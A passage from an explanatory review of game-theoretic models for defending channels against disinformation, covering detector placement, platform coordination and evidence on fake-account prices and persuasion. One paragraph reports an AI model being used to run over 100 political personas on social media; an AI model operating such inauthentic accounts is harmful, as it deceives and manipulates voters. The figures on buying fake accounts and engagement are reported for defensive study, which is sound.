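*Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) solves the general problem, in which each location has its own detection rate and several locations may cover the same pipe. The chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their individual chances of missing it, just as the defender's chances of failure are multiplied together in the election game. The attacker tries to maximise the expected number of missed attacks.

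Their exact method, *column generation*, works like double oracle but builds up a list of strategies only for the defender, because the probability of an attack on each pipe is enough to describe what the attacker does. Finding the defender's best response to those probabilities is NP-hard, and the method does it with an integer program.

To save time, the defender can replace the integer program with greedy selection, either adding the most useful detector at each step or starting with detectors everywhere and removing the least useful at each step. The defender can also use *multiplicative weights*, a no-regret method like Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each simulated round, the defender responds greedily and the attacker shifts probability towards the pipes where the defender would probably miss an attack.

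Bahamondes and Dahan prove that greedy removal misses at most 1/(1 − p)^d times the fewest possible attacks, where p is the highest detection rate and d is the largest number of locations that can monitor one pipe. Even a defender with no detectors meets this bound, so it guarantees very little, like the election game's factor of two when countermeasures are weak.

The experiments are more encouraging. On ten gas networks in Europe and the United States, with detection rates drawn at random between 50% and 100%, the methods that add detectors came within 1.5% of the optimum. The methods that remove detectors came within 6.6%, despite their stronger theoretical guarantee. Solving the German network exactly took over six hours, while the methods that add detectors took under a minute.

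The optimal lotteries still missed 56% to 78% of attacks, even though in eight of the ten networks the defender had enough detectors to watch 80% of the pipes at once. The attacker can choose the pipes that are hardest to watch, so the share of channels a team covers is a poor predictor of the share of campaigns it will find.

Multiplicative weights, the faster method, also produces a more complicated schedule. On the French network, it rotated among about 6,000 sets of positions, while the exact solution used 91. A small team could work with 91 sets but would probably need software for 6,000.

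### Spreading without being noticed

When a message passes from person to person, the attacker can't fully control who sees it, and the more widely it spreads, the more likely it is to reach a monitor. *Monitoring stealthy diffusion* (Haghtalab, Laszka and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for malware. Its model is based on computer worms such as Stuxnet, which had to stay hidden until it reached Iran's uranium-enrichment plants. Once defenders have a sample of a worm, they can write antivirus signatures and patch the weaknesses it uses.

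In their game, the attacker infects one computer and the infection spreads at random through the network. The attacker wins if the infection reaches a particular target no later than it reaches any of the defender's k monitors. If the starting point is random and the defender knows the odds, monitors have diminishing returns, because a second monitor adds nothing when the first would already have raised the alarm. Greedy placement then achieves about 63% of the best possible detection probability.

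If the attacker sees the monitors before choosing where to start, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, unless P = NP. Haghtalab and colleagues obtain a guarantee by allowing more monitors. With 100 possible starting points and an original budget of five, their bound requires about 1,150 monitors to guarantee 90% of what the best five would achieve. Their algorithms did much better than this bound in simulations. A defender who can hide or move the monitors avoids part of the problem.

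*Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (Tang, 2018) lets the defender randomise. It also counts the people an attack reaches instead of using a single target, which suits messages better. An attack succeeds if it would reach α people when left alone and no monitor notices it before it reaches β people. For example, with α = 1,000 and β = 200, the defender has to notice the message among its first 200 recipients. The later version, *Toward Robust Monitoring of Malicious Outbreaks* (2022), explains that β should be no larger than α because the defender needs time to react.

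An attacker who needs only a small audience should start from one person and keep the message from spreading too easily, but reaching a large audience requires starting from more people and accepting a higher risk. In Tang's model, the attacker can also change how readily the message crosses some links, for example by paying people to repost it.

Tang solves the game with double oracle and greedy placement of monitors, and proves that the defender's chance of success is at least 63% of the best possible. The test network has 8,114 computers, with 60 to 100 monitors and an attacker who picks up to 30 starting points. The defender did better with more monitors and with more time to react. These results are hard to rely on, because Tang's method for the attacker requires listing every combination of starting points, about 10⁸⁵ in this network, and Tang doesn't explain how the experiment was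 possible without doing so.

The attacker may also change tactics over time. In a model of malware with several variants, *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* finds that the attacker should favour fast spread at first and switch to favouring stealth at a certain point. Against that plan, monitoring is most likely to succeed early on.

### From malware to messages

Tang names rumours as a possible application of the monitoring game, and lecture slides from Washington University in Saint Louis list fake news and malware as the same kind of problem. But these games were designed for pipes and computer worms, and they apply to messages only if three conditions hold.

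A monitor must be able to recognise the campaign as well as see it. A known worm has a signature, but a single post from a coordinated campaign can look like an ordinary opinion, and the coordination may become visible only when the same post turns up in several places. If both monitors in the ten-group example have to see the message before the team recognises a campaign, the attacker does best with six groups instead of three, and the harm rises from 140 to 400. The 63% guarantees also no longer apply, because they depend on diminishing returns and here the first monitor is useless without the second.

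Discovery on one channel must also lead to action on the others. Antivirus companies can send a new signature to all their customers, but a platform that learns of a campaign from another platform may decide that the posts don't break its rules, as Reddit did with Spamouflage. Finally, the response has to come before most of the audience has seen the message, which is harder when a story peaks within hours.

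These games also leave out false alarms. A utility that sends staff to an undamaged pipe wastes some of their time, but a platform that removes a true story silences someone and makes its own warnings less believable.

### Why a better detector can lead to more lies

*Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* (Yang, Yao and Zhou, 2025, *Management Science*) models how liars respond to a detector that can raise false alarms. A sender knows whether its type is high or low, which can be read as having a true or a false story, and makes a claim. The detector then gives an imperfect signal of whether the claim is a lie, and the receiver judges the sender from both the claim and the signal.

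Better detection can increase or reduce lying. When the detector catches only a small share of lies, improving it makes low types lie more, because a claim that passes the detector becomes more believable. When it already catches a large share, improving it discourages lying. Yang and colleagues call these the persuasive and dissuasive effects.

A simplified example shows the persuasive effect. Suppose 30 sources have a true story and 70 could only tell a false one, and readers believe a claim only if it is at least as likely to be true as false. Without a detector, at most 30 of the 70 can lie before readers stop believing anyone. If a detector flags half of all lies and no true stories, up to 60 can lie, twice as many as before, because readers still see only 30 unflagged lies beside the 30 true stories.

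Ederer and Min, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, reach a similar result for a sender who commits in advance to a way of communicating. The sender lies more as detection improves. While detection is weak, the extra lying fully offsets the improvement, so neither side is better or worse off. Only strong detection helps the receiver and hurts the sender.

If a defender can choose how sensitive the detector is, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping false alarms as low as possible for any given rate of catching lies. They advise against trying to catch as many lies as possible, because a more sensitive detector also flags more true claims. When the underlying technology improves, the best detector may flag a smaller share of the disinformation than before.

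*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) applies a related model to network security. It finds that catching more lies encourages honesty more than avoiding false alarms does, and that deceivers sometimes benefit from very accurate detectors.

Checking a claim can also take time and money. In *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, Sadakane and Tam (2022) study a receiver who pays for each check. In the arrangement that is best for the receiver, senders with the best news report it truthfully, senders with the worst news make the same claims, and the receiver checks those claims at random. A fact-checker could apply this by concentrating random checks on the kinds of claim that liars gain most from imitating.

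All four models assume that people know how good the detector is and draw the right conclusion when a claim carries no warning. The persuasive effect would be weaker if readers ignored missing warnings. The sender in these models also chooses only what to say, while a real campaign could move to a channel without a detector.

A defender should still be careful about judging a detector by how much it flags. In the example with 100 sources, the detector flags 30 lies, but the number of lies that get past it hasn't changed. To estimate that number, the defender would have to check a random sample of the posts that the detector let through.

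## What if each channel has its own defender?

The models so far have a single defender who spreads one budget over every channel. In practice, separate companies own the channels, and an election authority has no power outside its own country. Each defender mostly protects its own users, and when one improves its protection, the attacker can move to another channel.

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) models this as a game between one attacker and n defenders, who each guard one target in the simplest version. A defender loses v if an attack on its target succeeds, and protecting the target costs c. Each defender chooses a probability of protecting its target. The attacker sees these probabilities and attacks the least protected target, choosing at random if several are tied.

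### Two platforms that protect too much

Suppose each of two platforms would lose 60 if a false story succeeded there, and full protection costs 40. If both protect themselves with probability q, the attacker uses each of them half the time, and each platform's expected loss is

½ × 60 × (1 − q) + 40 × q

A platform that raises q very slightly sends the attacker to the other platform. The first platform then pays only for its protection, 40 × q, and saves 30 × (1 − q) at almost no extra cost. The other platform responds in the same way, and both keep raising q until they have full protection and pay 40 each. Neither can then gain by cutting back, because the attacker would certainly choose it and its loss would rise towards 60.

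A joint owner would add up the losses of both platforms:

60 × (1 − q) + 80 × q = 60 + 20 × q

This is lowest at q = 0, so the joint owner would leave both platforms open and lose 60. Platforms acting separately lose 80, a third more. In general, Lou and colleagues find that separate defenders lose nc/v times as much as joint ones when v is between c and nc. Ten platforms with the same costs would spend 400 to avoid a single loss of 60.

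If platforms also lose something when the attacker attacks another one, the ratio levels off, but only because both totals then include that loss. The wasted spending still grows with every extra platform.

With one defender, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between platforms chooses the one the defender prefers. This assumption fails when each platform has its own defender, because the attacker can't break a tie in favour of both. If each platform expected the attacker to choose the other, both would stay open and one of them would be wrong. Lou and colleagues therefore have the attacker choose at random.

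### Two platforms that protect too little

The joint plan above counts only the platforms' own losses. Suppose a successful story does 100 in harm to the public, but the platform that carries it loses only 10. Protecting both platforms for 80 would then be worthwhile. But neither would pay 40 to avoid a loss of 10, and at any lower level of spending, each can gain by spending slightly more than the other, so there is no stable outcome. In the closest approximation to an equilibrium, each platform protects itself with probability v/c = 10/40 = 25%. The total loss is then 100 × 0.75 + 80 × 0.25 = 95.

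Protection can also fall short when stories spread between platforms. Suppose a story that gets through on either platform always reaches the other and costs each 60. If one platform is open, anything the other spends on protection is wasted, so both may stay open and lose 120 in total. If both have full protection, neither gains by dropping it, and they lose 80 in total. Both outcomes are stable, so platforms that don't coordinate can remain in the worse one.

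Lou and colleagues simulated this on networks of 64 targets, where a successful attack could spread along the links. With weak links, many separate defenders overspent. With strong links, the defenders underspent, and the shortfall was worst when a moderate number of defenders had several targets each. A defender with several neighbouring targets gains little by diverting an attack to a nearby target, which may also be its own. When every target had its own defender, spending was close to the best level again. On parts of three real power grids, overspending was more common even when links were fairly strong.

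### Where do attackers go?

Platforms differ widely in how well they protect themselves. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communication, tested seven platforms and found that they removed just over half of the fake accounts on average. X and VKontakte removed a larger share than the others, while Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share. But X was slow to remove Matryoshka's videos, so a platform can do well against one tactic and badly against another.

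In Lou and colleagues' model, all targets are equally valuable and the attacker always moves to the least protected one. According to Lawfare, the political scientist Tamar Mitts followed 114 militant and hate groups across 67 platforms and found that they did not simply go wherever moderation was weakest. This makes sense if platforms with weak moderation also have small audiences. But these groups want to keep their followers, and a disinformation operation with disposable accounts may find it easier to move.

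Displacement is hard to measure. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) looks at how users of Voat, a laxly moderated copy of Reddit, reacted when Reddit restricted several communities. The study tracked talk of migrating but couldn't match accounts between the two sites, and Voat was only one possible destination. Activity on Voat and talk of migrating didn't always rise together, so neither is a reliable measure of how many people moved.

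Users who move may also behave worse. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, found that posts by members of the Reddit community r/The_Donald became more toxic after the community migrated to its own site. The researchers suggest that the loss of Reddit's moderation may explain the change. A platform that counts only the posts it no longer carries will overestimate the harm it has prevented.

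### When users can leave too

A strict platform may lose users as well as attackers. In *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*, Sasaki and Langbort (2024) examine how strict a dominant platform can be before a popular news source leaves for an unregulated rival and takes followers with it.

The source reports on an event that has happened with probability μ. If the event has happened, the source says so. If it hasn't, the source claims that it has with probability β. Followers know β and believe the claim only if it is likely enough to be true. Being right is worth c to them when nothing has happened and 1 − c when the event has. They trust the source as long as β is no higher than

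β′ = μ(1 − c) / ((1 − μ)c)

Sasaki and Langbort use μ = 0.2 and c = 0.3 in most of their numerical examples, which makes β′ about 58%. This is how often a source with no rules to follow would lie when nothing had happened.

Platform A bans sources whose lying rate exceeds a limit, ρ. The source can comply or move to B. Followers who go with it keep getting its news but lose touch with friends who stay on A. At a lying rate of 58%, the news is worth nothing to them on balance, so the source has to lie less than that on B for anyone to follow.

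Suppose the source has 100 followers on A, and all of them see every claim. If it complies with the limit, it convinces 100 × (0.2 + 0.8ρ) people on average. On B, it could lie 40% of the time and keep 50 followers, which would convince 50 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 26. The strictest limit that keeps the source on A makes the two equal:

0.2 + 0.8ρ = 0.26

ρ = 7.5%

If only 35 followers would move, the source would convince about 18 people on B. It could convince 20 on A just by telling the truth, so A could forbid lying altogether.

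Platform A can therefore be stricter when its users have many friends there. In Sasaki and Langbort's simulations, it can also be stricter when messages travel far, because a tightly knit community between the source and distant users blocks the move to B. Sympathisers close to the source make strict rules harder to enforce, mainly when messages don't travel far. A rival's moderation policy can give it an advantage. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) shows in a different model that a platform with worse personalisation can beat one with better personalisation, even if the latter already has a community of users.

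The model assumes that people use one platform at a time. Sasaki and Langbort point out that if people use both, A can enforce any rule without losing them. But those users can still see the source's false claims on B, so the rule protects A's business better than it protects A's users. The limit also requires a record of the source's past claims, which a platform can build for a well-known influencer but not for an account that posts once and goes dormant.

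### When volunteers do the labelling

Some platforms leave part of the defence to their users. On X's Community Notes, volunteers choose which posts to work on, write notes that add context to them, and rate one another's notes. In *Private Blotto*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2025) model this as a Blotto game with no central commander, in which each volunteer decides alone where to put one unit of effort.

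The game has M posts and two groups of volunteers, with N_a and N_b members. A number represents each group's viewpoint. Every volunteer labels one post, and the post's final label is either the median or the mean of its labellers' viewpoints. Volunteers care about all the posts. Each labelled post adds a penalty equal to the distance between its label and the volunteer's own viewpoint, and each unlabelled post adds a fixed penalty c. An arrangement is stable if no volunteer can lower their total penalty by moving alone to another post.

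With two groups, the median simply means that the majority on a post wins, and a tie gives a label halfway between the two viewpoints. Suppose there are two posts, three volunteers from group A and one from group B, and c is high enough that nobody wants to leave a post empty. Two As are on the first post, and the third A is tied with B on the second. One A moves over from the first post and wins the second. That leaves a single A on the first post, so B moves there and ties it, and the chase begins again. The other possible arrangements aren't stable either. (Donahue and Kleinberg write that two posts always have a stable arrangement under the median, but this case is an exception.)

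With more than twice as many volunteers as posts, a stable arrangement always exists under the median, but it may waste a lot of effort. For example, with ten posts and 50 volunteers from each group, two As could label each of five posts, two Bs could label each of four, and the other 82 volunteers could all label the last post, where B leads by 42 to 40. This is stable because no single volunteer can change the result on any post by moving.

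Donahue and Kleinberg measure misallocated effort by how far the volunteers are from an even spread:

Σ_i ( |N_a/M − a_i| + |N_b/M − b_i| )

Here a_i and b_i are the numbers from each group on post i. The crowded arrangement scores 144. Under the mean, no stable arrangement can score more than 2M, which is 20 here, because an extra person always shifts the label and shifts it more on a quiet post. With 50 volunteers in each group, placing five from each on every post is stable and scores zero.

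The drawback of the mean is that a stable arrangement may not exist, even with very many volunteers. With two posts, there is none whenever both groups have an odd number of members and one has two more than the other. This happens only because people can't divide their effort between posts. With 101 volunteers against 99, switching posts would change the labels so little that most people probably wouldn't bother.

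Real systems usually have too few volunteers. Donahue and Kleinberg cite studies in which most posts had only one or two labels and the most common number of notes per user was one. With so few labels, the choice between median and mean makes little difference. One volunteer per post is stable if c, the loss from leaving their own post empty, is at least half the distance between the two viewpoints, because a volunteer gains half that distance by moving to an opponent's post and tying it. A platform can raise c by drawing attention to posts that still need notes.

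The model has no correct label, so an even spread of effort doesn't mean the labels are accurate. It also treats every post as equally important, although Donahue and Kleinberg discuss extensions that relax this assumption.

Volunteers who act independently are vulnerable to coordinated opponents. In the example with ten posts, three accounts working together could outvote the two people on any of the nine quiet posts. Community Notes is harder to manipulate than a majority vote because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. But research from 2026 found that coordinated accounts could make some poor notes appear to have such support, and X has added safeguards.

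### Pooling budgets

Defenders can waste effort even if they all want the same thing. Suppose two teams each watch the same channel half the time, at random. If they draw their shifts separately, the channel is covered 75% of the time. If they take turns, it is always covered, for the same amount of work. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate pooling.

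Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues (2013), in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, calculate how much such teams can lose. In one example with three equally valuable channels, one team can cover the first or the second, and the other can cover the second or the third. A joint lottery covers each channel two thirds of the time, while the best separate lotteries cover each 61.8% of the time. A joint lottery gives at most about 1.58 times the coverage of the best separate ones when all channels are equally valuable, but the possible loss has no limit when channels differ in value.

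Teams that plan one after another, each ignoring those still to come, can do much worse. For example, a German-speaking team and a French-speaking team might face ten channels in each language. Each team can watch all ten channels in its own language at once, or a single channel in the other. Together they could watch all 20 channels. But a team that plans as if it were alone will try to protect them all equally, and can cover each only one eleventh of the time. If both teams do this, no channel has a watcher more than 18% of the time. They could avoid this loss by agreeing who takes which language, without sharing any money.

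A full merger of budgets is harder, because the members have to decide which channels matter most, and each has a reason to exaggerate the importance of its own. Gan and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid wasted effort, leave every member at least as well off as before, and give nobody a reason to lie about their priorities. With three or more targets, even the last two conditions conflict. If members' priorities are already known, a procedure can avoid wasted effort and still protect each member, but it guarantees them only what they would get in the worst equilibrium without coordination.

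A public body could instead pay defenders to divide the work. In *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021), a coordinator compensates defenders for part of their losses on chosen targets, which encourages them to concentrate on different areas. The defenders stay independent, but the coordinator needs money and has to predict how they will respond.

### Sharing signals

Platforms can also share what they find, so that discovery on one channel leads to removal on all. But sharing lets each platform rely on the others to search.

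Suppose a campaign will cost each of two platforms 60 unless one of them finds it, and monitoring costs 40. If they share signals, only one needs to monitor, for a total cost of 40, but each would prefer the other to pay. In the equilibrium where both decide at random, each monitors a third of the time, because the expected loss from not monitoring (60 × 2/3) then equals the monitoring cost of 40. Neither is monitoring 44% of the time, and their combined expected costs, including monitoring, are 80. They would have paid the same if each had monitored separately, so sharing saves nothing here without an agreement on who pays.

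A platform may also fail to act on a warning. In late 2023, Meta publicly named 90 accounts on X that belonged to networks it had removed. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* describes activity on X by the Chinese and Russian networks before and after Meta named the accounts.

Outside researchers once helped circulate such findings. According to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, many using data from the platforms. Critics then portrayed the work as censorship. Their worry is partly reasonable, because if every platform acts on the same list, one mistaken entry can silence a person on all of them. Platforms can also honestly disagree about the same posts, as they did over Spamouflage.

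### Common rules

If every platform had the same rules and enforced them equally well, an attacker would gain little by moving. The source in Sasaki and Langbort's model would have no reason to leave A for a smaller platform with the same limit on lying. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) concludes from a large experiment that platforms won't willingly reduce toxic content by diversifying feeds, because they would lose engagement. It recommends regulation that covers all platforms, since users can switch between them.

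Rules that apply only to the largest platforms can create refuges for disinformation on platforms just below the size threshold. Lawfare gives the example of Telegram, which has come close to the size at which the EU's strictest obligations apply but has avoided designation. Extending these obligations to every small platform would remove the refuges, but the cost of complying could drive some of those platforms out of business.

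The two-platform examples suggest that a rule requiring full protection could help if stories spread freely between platforms, by cutting their joint loss from 120 to 80. If stories stay where they start and the platforms bear all the harm, the rule would leave them with a loss of 80 when 60 was possible.

To adopt common rules, platforms must also agree on what to remove. *Why the Fight Against Online Extremism Keeps Failing* reports that violent groups find fewer safe havens where platforms' policies have become more alike, but it recommends aligning policies only on content that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as explicit calls for violence. False claims about a candidate are often more contested. Voluntary agreement looks less likely than it did, because Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* reports that the companies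 that once set industry standards now appear to be in retreat.

Even binding rules may not protect every channel equally. The EU's largest platforms all have the same legal obligations, yet *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) documents recurring failures in how they handled political advertising and coordinated accounts before Hungary's April 2026 election. If some platforms enforce a common rule less well than others, an attacker can still move to the least protected one.

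## How well do the models fit real campaigns and real defences?

To use the election game, a defender needs figures for both sides' budgets, the audience of each channel, the chance that a message persuades someone (p) and the chance that protection works (q). There is now fairly good evidence on attackers' channels and costs, but less on persuasion. Most of the persuasion evidence suggests that p is far smaller than the values used in Wilder and Vorobeychik's experiments.

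### Which channels attackers use

In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) collected posts about the US election from X, Telegram and Facebook in May and June 2024. They looked for accounts that shared unusually similar sets of links, then kept only the tightly connected clusters. Most of the coordinated accounts on X and Telegram belonged to one large cluster that promoted the same websites. The coordinated Facebook accounts were largely separate.

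On Telegram, about 1% of accounts posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated sites, in more than 2,000 messages. How useful this is to a defender depends on what counts as a channel. A defender who treats each account as a channel could cover nearly half of those links by guarding about 150 accounts, while one who treats Telegram as a single channel has to watch all 15,537 in the data.

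Coordination is a poor sign of falsehood. When Cinus and colleagues searched for accounts posting near-identical text, all 16 that they found on Facebook belonged to the network of The Young Turks, a left-leaning US news programme, and almost nothing those accounts posted was misleading. The accounts that shared links and those that shared text overlapped by at most 1.3%. The games assume a single attacker with one budget, but these data look more like several campaigns running side by side.

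The EEAS found that most of the incidents it recorded in 2025 involved several accounts posting the same content on several platforms. Campaigns tended to choose platforms according to the audience they wanted to reach. Campaigns about Ukraine and eastern Europe often used Telegram, campaigns aimed at particular African countries used Facebook groups and pages, and hundreds of anonymous TikTok accounts spread pro-Kremlin stories before the Czech parliamentary election. The attacker in the election game would behave the same way if no channels were protected.

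It is much harder to tell whether attackers avoid guarded channels, the behaviour that makes randomising worthwhile. X accounts for most of the material in the EEAS records, even though it removes fake accounts more reliably than most other platforms. That could mean attackers don't care much about protection, or only that X's data are easier to get.

Timing seems more predictable than location. Nearly half of the incidents followed a specific event, such as an election or breaking news. According to the EEAS, Russian operations against elections in 2025 went through the same three stages: they attacked candidates months ahead, exploited domestic disputes during the campaign, and cast doubt on the vote in the last weeks. The election game does not model timing, so an inspection game, in which the defender decides when to use a limited number of checks, would fit this pattern better.

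### What a fake account costs

Most platforms send a code by text message to anyone opening an account, and vendors sell access to phone numbers that receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The average price is about $0.10 on X and Instagram, $0.11 on TikTok, $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. For $100, an attacker could buy about 1,000 verifications on X but fewer than 100 on WhatsApp.

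The same researchers looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suggest this is because WhatsApp and Telegram users can see an account's phone number, so an influence operation needs local numbers, whereas most people wouldn't notice that a Facebook account posting about an election was registered in another country.

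Engagement is also cheap to buy. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) spent €252 in autumn 2025 and received about 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views on their test posts from 30,011 fake accounts.

In the election game, every channel uses one unit of the attacker's budget. When one channel costs ten times as much as another, an attacker with a fixed budget should compare how many people each one can persuade per dollar. Defenders can also try to raise prices, which the games don't model. In April 2025, the United Kingdom banned SIM farms, which hold the thousands of phone cards behind services that supply fake accounts. That year, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network that had supplied 49 million fake accounts, according to the EEAS.

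### What AI has changed

Generative AI has also made it cheaper to produce content for these accounts to post. The EEAS found AI tools used in 41 incidents in 2024 and 147 in 2025, or 27% of the 2025 total. Operators used them to write articles in many languages, clone voices and make videos. But the EEAS describes much of the output as low-quality, with little engagement from real people.

AI can also control what the accounts do. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its AI model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook, including when each one liked, shared or commented on posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

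A policy brief by the election-monitoring network EPDE (2026) cites an April 2026 NATO study whose main concern is artificial amplification by systems built on language models. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include an analysis by the company Cyabra, which found that newer fake accounts use AI-written text to join existing conversations instead of posting spam in bulk. If this makes the accounts harder to detect, AI weakens the defence as well as enlarging the attacker's budget.

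Nobody has a good estimate of attackers' total budgets. The previous EEAS report covered more than 500 incidents and 38,000 accounts and channels, according to the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation by hostile states a 'threat to democracies'*. The number of accounts and channels for 2025 was 10,500, even though fake accounts had not become hard to get. The difference may reflect which operations the EEAS investigated more than how many accounts attackers had.

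### What a larger attacker budget does to the equilibrium

The earlier game with channels of 60, 40 and 20 people shows the effect. The defender has one team and perfect protection, and the attacker can use one, two or all three channels:

| Channels the attacker can use | Harm with no defence | Best coverage of the 60, 40 and 20 channels | Harm with best coverage | Harm if the team always guards the 60 |
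|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 24 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 67%, 33%, 0% | 46.7 | 60 |
| 3 | 120 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60 | 60 |

Randomising saves 16 people against the weakest attacker, 13 against the next weakest and none against an attacker who uses every channel. In the last case, the defender doesn't have to guess which channels will be attacked and should guard those where protection saves the most votes.

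Cheap accounts and automatic translation bring real campaigns closer to the last row, at least when a channel means a whole platform. If most campaigns post on every major platform, a defender gains little by randomising among platforms. Within a platform, an attacker must still choose among thousands of groups or accounts, because even a well-funded attacker can't use them all. Monitoring is a different case, because each extra channel an attacker uses raises its risk of discovery.

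An attacker can also spend the money on more accounts in the same place. In the Blotto games, when the attacker is already stronger, doubling its budget halves what the defender keeps. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) found a weaker effect in retweets from the 2019 UK election campaign. Coordinated accounts retweeted sooner than others and drew in slightly more people. But links between coordinated and ordinary accounts never exceeded about half of the links in a chain of retweets, however many coordinated accounts took part.

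Arithmetic may explain some of that ceiling. If two kinds of account connected at random, links between the two kinds would make up at most half of the total on average. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that ten times as many accounts on one platform would do ten times the harm.

### How persuasive the messages are

Most data on real campaigns measure attention. On Telegram, for example, Cinus and colleagues found that posts by coordinated accounts had a median of 297 views, forwards and replies combined, while more than half of other posts had none. These counts don't measure how many people changed their minds, and some of the views may have come from other fake accounts.

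In one of the few studies to connect exposure with votes, Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched Americans' survey answers with the posts from Russia's 2016 campaign that had appeared in their Twitter feeds. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and people who strongly identified as Republicans saw the most. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. In the election game, a message seen mainly by committed supporters of the attacker's candidate does almost no harm, because they would vote for that candidate anyway.

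Ordinary campaigning doesn't seem to move many votes either. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact from campaigns has, on average, no effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. In Wilder and Vorobeychik's experiments, the average chance of switching someone's vote is one in ten, which looks very high compared with these results. A false story could, however, be more persuasive than a leaflet.

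Conversations with AI models may be an exception. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in experiments around recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, talking to a model that argued for one candidate changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to the model.

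If p is lower by the same factor on every channel and audiences are separate, the best plan stays the same. In the two-channel game, if the message is 100 times less persuasive, the defender still guards one channel with probability 60% and the other with probability 40%. But the expected harm falls from 24 people to 0.24, and randomising saves 0.16 people instead of 16. The defender should then ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

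A low p also makes overlapping audiences easier to model. Two messages with persuasion probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined effect of 0.28, a little less than their sum. With probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the combined effect is 0.002998, almost exactly their sum. At such low probabilities, the attacker's returns hardly diminish, and adding up the channels' effects is nearly correct.

The game also counts only switched votes. In the last stage of the Russian pattern, the attacker tries to keep people from voting. The rival loses one vote for each supporter who stays home, but the other candidate doesn't gain one, so a defender could count this as half a switch. Lasting distrust of elections is harder to include, because there is no agreed way to convert it into votes.

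### How well countermeasures work

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked after five weeks how many of the fake accounts still existed, and after four weeks how much of the engagement they had bought was still visible:

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still visible |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
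| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. The study gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement.

These percentages aren't values of q, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues kept their posts non-political and because an account removed after five weeks has had plenty of time to spread a story. A platform that removes 82% of fake accounts within five weeks may prevent very little of the harm from a story released two days before a vote.

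Experiments on warning labels come closer to measuring q. In 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with about 14,000 participants in total. Labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among participants who trusted fact-checkers least.

If we read the first figure as q = 0.276, protection is too weak for randomising to help in the game with 60 and 40 people, so the defender should always label the larger channel. Randomising would help only if the smaller channel were at least 72% as valuable as the larger.

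Corrections can change what people believe without changing how they vote. During the 2016 US campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people fact-checks of claims by Donald Trump. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favourably people saw him. The false claims may not have won him many votes, but either way, a defender can't assume that a 28% fall in belief means a 28% fall in switched votes.

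*How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) groups countermeasures by whether they prepare people before they see a false story, limit its spread or correct it afterwards. The review found few studies comparing these types, so it was unclear which worked best. The games require this comparison because a defender choosing between labels on one channel and removal on another needs a q for each.

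### Coordinated groups in the Israel-Hamas war

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.5 million posts, nearly all from October to December 2023. They identified 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts in total. Most of the groups repeatedly retweeted the same few accounts, and the others copied and pasted the same text.

To find misleading claims, the researchers took the 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had retweeted. A language model flagged 12 of these, and one researcher checked the 12 against outside sources. The count therefore excludes any misleading posts that the model missed.

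The 12 posts came from only three groups. Six were in the largest group, which mainly amplified accounts linked to Iran's supreme leader, and five were in a group that retweeted an Indian fact-checking organisation. The last was in a group built around an Indonesian news account. If misleading posts were scattered at random among the 191, they would be this concentrated only 3.9% of the time. (A fourth group spread one of the same claims by copying and pasting it, which the count of retweets left out.)

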